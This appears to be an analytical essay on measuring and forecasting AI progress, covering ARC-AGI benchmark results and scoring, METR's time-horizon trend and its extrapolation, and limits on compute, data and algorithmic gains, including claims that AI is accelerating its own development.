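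Chollet designed the test now called ARC-AGI-1 to measure this efficiency. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with red. The tasks need only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry, and people take about 30 seconds per task on average. Every task has a different rule, so memorising solutions doesn't help, and each task has too few examples to learn its rule statistically.

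Chollet therefore expected larger models trained on more text to keep scoring poorly on the test, and for five years they did. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. Specialised programs did better, and the winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the tests, later conceded that such methods could solve a large share of the tasks, so solving them was little evidence of general intelligence.

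By late 2024, the best competition entry had scored 55.5% on the ARC-AGI benchmark. The target was 85%, so Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) still called the benchmark unbeaten in *ARC Prize 2024* on 5 December. Two weeks later, ARC Prize announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute to answer. OpenAI had trained the preview on some of the public tasks. In April 2025, OpenAI released a different version of o3, which scored 53% at its medium setting.

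The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the breakthrough to reasoning while answering, and reports that models without it still did poorly in March 2026. Chollet was therefore right that a larger pretrained model would not be enough. But models overcame the test using RL and long reasoning, which now also count as scaling, without a fundamentally different kind of system.

### How ARC-AGI-2 fell

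ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with more steps. People take about five minutes per task on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. A year later, four teams passed 85% and the winner reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Commercial models did better still, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

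ARC Prize suspects that developers' models had learned the format. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. A developer could have a model invent new ARC-like tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of such tasks, a supposedly new task would resemble one the model had already practised. However, the colour mapping proves only that the training data included ARC material, which could have come from ordinary web pages.

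Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, about a twentieth of GPT-2's size, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. A network that small can't have broad abilities, which suggests that at least a third of those tasks can be solved without them.

The software around a model also affects benchmark scores. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard using an open model from Alibaba. In this system, several agents write programs that transform the grids, test them on the examples and pass their solutions to another agent for revision. Frieder credits many complementary choices for the score, so the score partly measures human engineering.

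### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. A player might discover that one key rotates an arm, that the arm can push blocks, and that the level ends when a block reaches a certain corner. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public, and the designers made the private ones harder and deliberately different.

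The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level, the credit is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. Thinking doesn't count as an action. If people need 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

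When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any frontier model, 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic also stayed below 1%. A model could score this low and still have understood something. If it finished only the first of five levels, using three times as many actions as people, it would get 1/15 × 1/9, or 0.7%. Squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions also makes progress look more sudden. If a model went from using four times as many actions as people to twice as many, and then to the same number, its score would rise from 6% to 25% to 100%.

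ARC Prize relaxed the scoring after early use. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best human player on each level. On at least one level, a lucky first choice could decide whether a player matched that baseline, so ARC Prize switched to the median player. It also let models earn slightly more than full credit on a level they completed unusually efficiently, to offset a weaker result on another. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, though the new baseline could matter more for a strong model. If the second-best player needed 25 actions on a level and the median player needed 30, a model that took 30 would have gone from 69% to full credit.

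### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness, the software used to run the model. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's own harness, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

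*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) criticises the widely repeated comparison between GPT-5.6's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9%, because only the lower score came from the standard harness. It also points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, far above its best standard score. But the title overstates the harness's role, because the score in the standard harness still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which no change of harness can explain.

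Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Nobody gave the model the rules of the games. It seems that Astra could usually work out what to do but lost track when it had to rebuild its understanding from notes. The adapter may make the comparison with people fairer, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Other models show similar gaps. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2%.

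With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than people, averaging 51.7% fewer per level and beating the human baseline on 96% of levels. This baseline overstates typical human performance, because it includes only players who completed the level. ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each one. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, people finished 42% of attempts (145 of 342). By this measure, Astra clearly passed the unfamiliar-task bar, at least for games of this type.

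Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 a game. So whether Astra learns more efficiently than people depends on whether we measure efficiency by actions or by money.

Custom tools contributed less to the headline result than some accounts imply. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and the model wrote a set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finder, then added rules for combat and the guards' movements. Human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its software together. In the standard harness, Astra could only write notes, but it developed a shorthand for its plans and the positions of objects.

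Tools matter more for weaker models. Tufa Labs won the first mid-season ARC-AGI-3 prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. It also won the final competition, scoring 72.56%. Frieder's system, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses for each game.

But a harness designed for particular games may not help with others. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built one around three public games. On a variant of another game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it.

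### Did the models gain the ability or learn the format?

OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, and ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, though not AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed that the model builds explicit symbolic descriptions of its surroundings, which he has long argued AI needs. But he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended work.

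There is good evidence that the models learned something general. The private games differ from the public ones in their rules and goals, so to win, a model has to explore, form a guess and revise it rather than replay known solutions. Astra did this in fewer actions than people did. Models from Google and Anthropic passed 97% within the next ten weeks, so the result doesn't depend on one company's methods.

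However, ARC Prize had released a preview of the format in July 2025, more than a year before Astra's test. The games have fixed rules and a clear winning condition, so it is easy to generate similar ones and use them for RL. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did this. If it did, Astra could have learned what such games usually contain and which experiments are worth trying first.

Action counts can't show how generally intelligent a player is, because they cover only the player's experience within the game. A player who has practised a million similar games should need few actions to master the next one. People also bring years of experience with objects, tools and often video games. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for earlier experience, but ARC-AGI-3's score leaves it out because nobody can measure it in a comparable way for people and models.

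Comparing scores on successive ARC tests gives some evidence of how widely a model's reasoning ability extends. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so its skill at inferring rules from grids did not carry over to discovering rules by acting. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, 83.9% and 81.7%, but score 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A difference in harness might explain part of this gap, but probably not most of it. A high ARC-AGI-2 score therefore seems to reflect a broader ability in some models than in others.

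The two explanations are compatible, because practice on a wide range of games could teach a model to explore unfamiliar ones. The strongest models have most likely acquired a real ability to learn small, rule-bound worlds with definite goals, helped by training on similar tasks. We don't yet know how much of that ability would carry over to a different format, or to a task in which the rules change and nobody tells the model when it has succeeded. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will instead test whether models can create new ideas.

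## How far can capability trends be extended into the future?

Many AI forecasts are made by plotting some measure of ability against model release date and extending the line. Forecasters most often use METR's chart of time horizons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, called the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". How far forecasters can extend the line depends on what it measures, its shape and whether the causes of the trend last.

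### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete self-contained tasks as quickly as they can, and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. METR's staff also look for runs in which the agent cheated.

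For each model, METR fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of human time:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. A model with a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1 would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 67% of four-hour tasks and 33% of sixteen-hour tasks.

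A horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The success rate is an average over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer or a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

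### From an hour to a working month

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best public model had a time horizon of about an hour. The later estimates in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks. The exception is the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | Horizon | Confidence interval |
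|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widened because there were few tasks left that the models could fail. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It then built a harder set, and in November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026) repeats a description of 27 hours as about a working week in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, but it is closer to three and a half working days.

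The estimated pace has also changed. In METR's first chart, which covered 2019 to early 2025, horizons doubled every 196 days, which METR rounds to 7 months. With the larger set of tasks, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The November estimate is about 3.6 months. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is a little slower than METR's figure. But the two endpoints come from different sets of tasks, so this rough check can't show that either number is wrong.

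To extend the trend, we multiply the doubling time by the number of doublings still needed:

months = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach that length in about 9 months, around the end of summer 2027. At 7 months per doubling, they would reach it in about 18 months, in mid-2028.

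The calculation assumes that the tasks stay the same in kind. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and it expects horizons on economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers self-driving and computer use, among other fields, but METR cautions that much of this data is less solid than the data on software. If models' horizon in some field were a hundred times shorter, they would need 6.6 more doublings to reach a working month there, which would add two years at the fast pace and nearly four at the slow one.

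The extrapolation also assumes that a 50% success rate is enough. If β is 1, a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, so month-long work at 80% success would come two doublings later. The 99% horizon would be 99 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or about 16 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

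Naam estimates that models' 80% horizons on real work inside AI companies are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the same models' ECI scores were 33 and 41 times longer. The true ratios are uncertain because the longer horizons were not measured directly and employees may assign some tasks that no one could complete as stated. If OpenAI's ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, or 18 months at the fast pace. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and the benchmark trend can't be used to date progress on real work.

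Finally, the sum assumes that whatever caused the past doublings, such as the rapid early growth in RL, will continue at the same rate.

### Exponential, S-curve or a line with breaks?

As with the two laws for RL, early results can't show whether a plateau is near. Suppose E is the horizon an exponential trend would give, and K is a ceiling. An S-curve with the same early growth gives

S = E / (1 + E/K)

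While E is far below K, the denominator is nearly 1 and the curves almost coincide. The table uses a 3.6-month doubling time and two possible ceilings, in hours.

| Months from November 2026 | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 2,000 | S-curve, ceiling 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −17 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 27 | 27 | 24 |
| 9 | 167 | 154 | 91 |
| 22 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 182 |

So far, even the S-curve with the low ceiling would have fallen only 12% below the exponential. METR could not have noticed a difference that small, because its interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. After two more years, the two curves would differ by a factor of 11.

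METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small changes in the early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling from the chart, but they aren't evidence that there is no ceiling or that it is far away.

The curve could also bend upwards. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared how well eight curve shapes predicted four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML V2. The shapes ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each shape to the earliest models, predicted the results of later ones, then added another model to the fit and repeated the process. It mainly judged the shapes on predictions up to six months ahead.

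On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line did best. But on any one measure, several steepening curves did about as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The choice of curve has little effect on a six-month forecast but a large effect on a five-year one, because the two straight lines imply steady progress, while a hyperbola, one of the steepening curves, implies that progress soon becomes unlimited.

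Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for curves that change slope in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). For an error y and a resource x, such as compute, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · Π (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

The Π multiplies together one factor for each break. In each factor, dᵢ is where the break occurs, cᵢ is how much the slope changes, and fᵢ is how gradual the change is. The formula reduces to an ordinary power law with a floor, a, when there are no breaks. With enough breaks, it can describe flat stretches, sudden gains and scores that get worse before they get better.

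This flexibility helps describe past results, but predicting the next break requires some trace of it in the data. Suppose c₁ is 0.1 and we measure at a tenth of the compute where the break occurs. If the break is gradual, with f₁ at 1, the avoidable error is already about 1% below the old line, which careful measurements might reveal. If the break is sharp, with f₁ at 0.1, the difference is less than one part in a billion, so even careful measurements would not reveal the break in advance.

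Capability trends plotted against time have changed slope before. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, and Epoch AI finds that METR's time-horizon trend steepened by 40% that October. A forecast that extended the earlier ECI trend would have been too low within a year.

Some recent scores are also above the newer, steeper line. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at 14 points a year the best score would have reached about 167 or 168 by early November 2026. In Epoch AI's newsletter that month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is about half a year ahead of the trend. Part of this lead may come from changes to the index, because Lee had put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and its score in the newsletter was 169. One model, or two if we count GPT-6.2 Astra, is also too few to establish a new slope.

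### Did each company speed up only once?

According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI and then Anthropic each sped up once, when they adopted large-scale RL. If that is right, the industry trend should slow after every leading company has adopted it, unless somebody finds another method with gains as large.

METR interprets Anthropic's recent progress differently. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying estimate that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's AECI have risen at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

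*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current speed-up, and tentatively attributes most of it to AI's help with research. If so, the trend would be much harder to extend with a straight line, because the gain from AI's help could grow as the models improve. A gain from adopting RL should fade or at most leave the slope at its new level.

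Both accounts put the change in late 2025, so the timing fits either one. METR also accepts that other factors probably played a larger role at that point, so nostalgebraist's explanation of how the speed-up began could still be right. The size of the change is uncertain too. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this estimate may be lower because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

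Part of the change may be a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with one step up when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. That explanation is hard to maintain once the unreleased models that METR saw are included. The pseudonymous dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

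These readings fit the past year equally well but lead to different forecasts. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. Over the next two years, a return to the old slope would add about 30 points, dprkay's slope about 50 and METR's about 58. Outsiders can do little to determine which forecast is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

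### Does "exponential" depend on the choice of units?

Ability has no natural unit, so the shape of a trend depends partly on the scale used to measure it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, while the best ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year. Plotted over time, horizons curve upwards ever more steeply and ECI scores follow a nearly straight line, although both describe much the same models. Plotting the logarithm of the horizon makes that trend roughly straight too.

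Progress appears to slow down on a third scale, hourly reliability, which is the chance that a model works for an hour without making a fatal mistake. If that chance is the same for every hour, a horizon of 1 hour corresponds to a reliability of 50%, 27 hours to 97.5%, and 167 hours (a working month) to 99.6%. The models have therefore gained 47 percentage points since early 2025, and reaching a working month would add only 2 more.

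None of these scales is the true one. Measured in hours of human work, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added nearly 7 hours in under three months, more than all earlier progress combined, but few people who used both models would say it was that large an advance. Hours still have a practical meaning that the other scales lack, because an employer who wants to hand over a three-day project cares whether a model can finish it. The exponential trend therefore describes which projects models can complete and doesn't show that their intelligence is exploding.

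Even as a claim about projects, the trend depends on how much harder tasks get as they get longer. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty rose steadily with each doubling, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

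This casts some doubt on the 2024 acceleration in METR's chart. Between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon rose from 5 minutes to an hour in nine months, doubling every 2.6 months. Most of that rise was in the range where extra minutes added little difficulty, so part of the acceleration was probably an effect of measuring difficulty in human time. Growth in the ECI, which doesn't use human times, also sped up that year, which suggests that some of the acceleration was real. More recent doublings were above 30 minutes, where Fithian's result gives no reason to discount them.

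The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its original set with the larger one, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. METR thinks the estimates changed because the new tasks had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Errors in the human times distort the trend less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for failed human attempts and for tasks that nobody had been able to time reliably. A plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every recorded time is double the true time, every horizon is doubled too, and the ratios between models stay the same. Only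 an error that grows with task length would change the trend's slope. For example, if METR gave its longest tasks to its best people, its recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and it would have underestimated recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

In reply to the broader objection, METR points out that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and that similar trends in other fields make it less likely that the pattern comes from one choice of tasks. A METR researcher, speaking personally, added that the logistic curve isn't responsible, because a much cruder curve also produces an exponential. The researcher thinks the pattern arises because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly across doublings in the time humans need to complete them, and models complete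 a roughly constant number of additional tasks each month. This answers the charge that the exponential is a mathematical artefact, but it also means the forecast relies on the next doubling in task length being about as hard for developers as the last one.

### How far ahead is an extension defensible?

One option is to stop extending the trend when the disagreement over the doubling time exceeds the measurement error. The table starts from 27 hours.

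| Months ahead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 hours | 49 hours | 1.8 |
| 12 | 272 hours | 89 hours | 3.1 |
| 24 | 2,740 hours | 291 hours | 9.4 |

Errors in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3. The two forecasts differ by less than that at six months and by somewhat more at a year. By two years, models would complete projects of more than a working year under one forecast and less than two months under the other.

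Past breaks in the trends suggest a similar limit. The ECI and METR's time horizon both sped up in 2024, and Anthropic's progress seems to have sped up again in late 2025. If breaks come every year or two, a six-month forecast will usually avoid one, but a three-year forecast probably won't. Epoch AI's comparison of curves also supports only short forecasts, because it mainly tested predictions over six months and never beyond a year. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought that guess was far too low, but it is close to METR's latest figure.

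Longer forecasts depend heavily on the method. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used several methods in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, extending developers' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028, and a fuller model in which AI speeds up its own development gave February 2027. Several of these methods use the same year of data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Three months earlier, the team's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now infer from METR's report.

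Measurement will also become harder as horizons grow. Timing two people on each of 50 month-long tasks would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. METR already relies heavily on estimates. In January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the new set are also estimates. Long projects also tend to involve changing goals and other people, so a program can score fewer of them. A future horizon of 2,000 hours might therefore depend more on METR's guesses about how long people would take than on measured human times.

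Extending the current trend by six months to a year is reasonable for well-specified software tasks, provided the forecast range covers both doubling times. On that forecast, models could reach a 50% horizon of one working month in the second half of 2027, though this is far from certain. Two or three years ahead, the trend is only one of several scenarios, and choosing among them requires evidence about what causes it. METR has too few open-ended tasks, and too short a record on them, to fit a trend for open-ended work.

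## Can computing power, data and research effort keep growing?

A scaling law relates a model's loss to the resources that go into it, but it doesn't show that those resources will keep growing. Returns diminish, so developers who want steady gains must keep multiplying their compute rather than adding a fixed amount each year. If a company starts with 10 units of compute and adds 10 a year, its compute doubles in the first year but grows by only 10% in the tenth.

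The training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Most of this growth came from higher spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Together, these would increase training compute 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the observed rate.

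The current growth rate of training compute is less certain than the average rate. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest known training run, although xAI had presented the model a year earlier. If the trend had continued, the largest run would have been five times as large by then. Companies may well have completed a run of that size without disclosing it.

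### Chips, time and electricity

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than that only if they last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips.

Training runs can't keep getting much longer. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, the largest runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, the largest run's share of the world's chips would have to double every year to stay on the fivefold trend. A company that started with 5% of the chips would need all of them in a little over four years.

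The leading developers still have some room to increase their computing power because they use only a minority of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI expects they may use a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on total chip production. Speeding up that production would be hard because capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each of which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the whole site ran at 40% of that speed for nine months, it would complete about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations, or 28 times the total used to train Grok 4. The fivefold trend, counted from July 2025, reaches that size in August 2027, so existing hardware could keep one company on the trend until then. Meta's Hyperion site should have 2.5 times the capacity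 of Colossus 2 by January 2028, but the trend requires faster growth than that. To stay on it, developers would have to spread their largest runs over several sites.

Electricity may become the tightest limit. The largest data centres draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and sites of that size take about two years to build. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030. The central estimates were 2 × 10²⁹ operations for electricity, 9 × 10²⁹ for chip production and 2 × 10³⁰ for data, all with wide ranges. If training runs grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would reach the electricity limit in spring 2029. Epoch AI's latest view is that the trends seem set to continue slightly longer, through 2030. After either date, training compute could still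 grow as fast as chip and power supplies do.

### Data

Extra spending does little to increase the amount of text people write. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how many times developers can usefully train on the same text. Their range was 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and they expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032.

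Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives a rough estimate of when the data would run out. At that ratio, training on D tokens takes about 0.3 × D² operations, so training on all 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. If the fivefold trend continues, training runs would reach that size around the end of 2027. Developers who train small models for longer would run out of data sooner, while those who spend much of their compute on RL would run out later.

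Developers can also have models write new training text, called synthetic data. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed the main risk in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output, and later generations got worse, losing rare content first. If a fact appears in one text in a million and a model writes a million texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case the next generation cannot learn it.

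Developers can avoid this collapse by keeping the human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the earlier data with keeping it, using a simple statistical model. If each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so it is ten times as large after ten. If the output is added to all the earlier data, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.6, times its original size.

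Avoiding collapse does not by itself make a model better. When a model writes a million solutions to mathematics problems and a program discards the wrong ones, the remaining solutions are better than the model's average output, so it can learn from them. Without such a check, training on its own text mostly reinforces what the model already does. Synthetic data is therefore a better substitute for human text in subjects where answers can be checked than in open-ended ones.

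For other subjects, developers pay experts to write examples and build training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way of grading them. TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If a task takes five hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour, a million tasks cost $500 million, and experts don't get cheaper every year as computing does. Models can build environments too, but somebody still has to make sure the grading rewards good work.

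### Getting more from the same compute

Better methods can replace some of the compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calls these improvements "compute multipliers", a term Anthropic has used. A new method that reaches the same loss with a third of the operations has a multiplier of 3. Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier.

Researchers measure a multiplier by training models with the old and new methods at several levels of compute and comparing how much compute each needs to reach a given loss. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated the multiplier for the whole field, using published results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months, which gives a multiplier of about 2.8 a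 year. If compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute would grow about 14-fold a year.

But many of these gains may depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested important inventions of the period in small models. Even with estimates from other studies added, they could explain less than a hundredfold improvement, whereas earlier work had implied a 22,000-fold one. They then found that the biggest contribution came from the switch to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, whose advantage over older networks grows with compute. If future inventions are similar, researchers will need large experiments to discover them, and a developer whose compute has stopped growing will gain less from them.

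### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Research effort may be the fastest-growing input. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as it was before October 2025.

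The public can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including, as Mowshowitz notes, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR's staff had also not expected a large acceleration, so they are unlikely to have read the data wishfully.

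Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, which would make it rise faster when a company concentrates on those tasks. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

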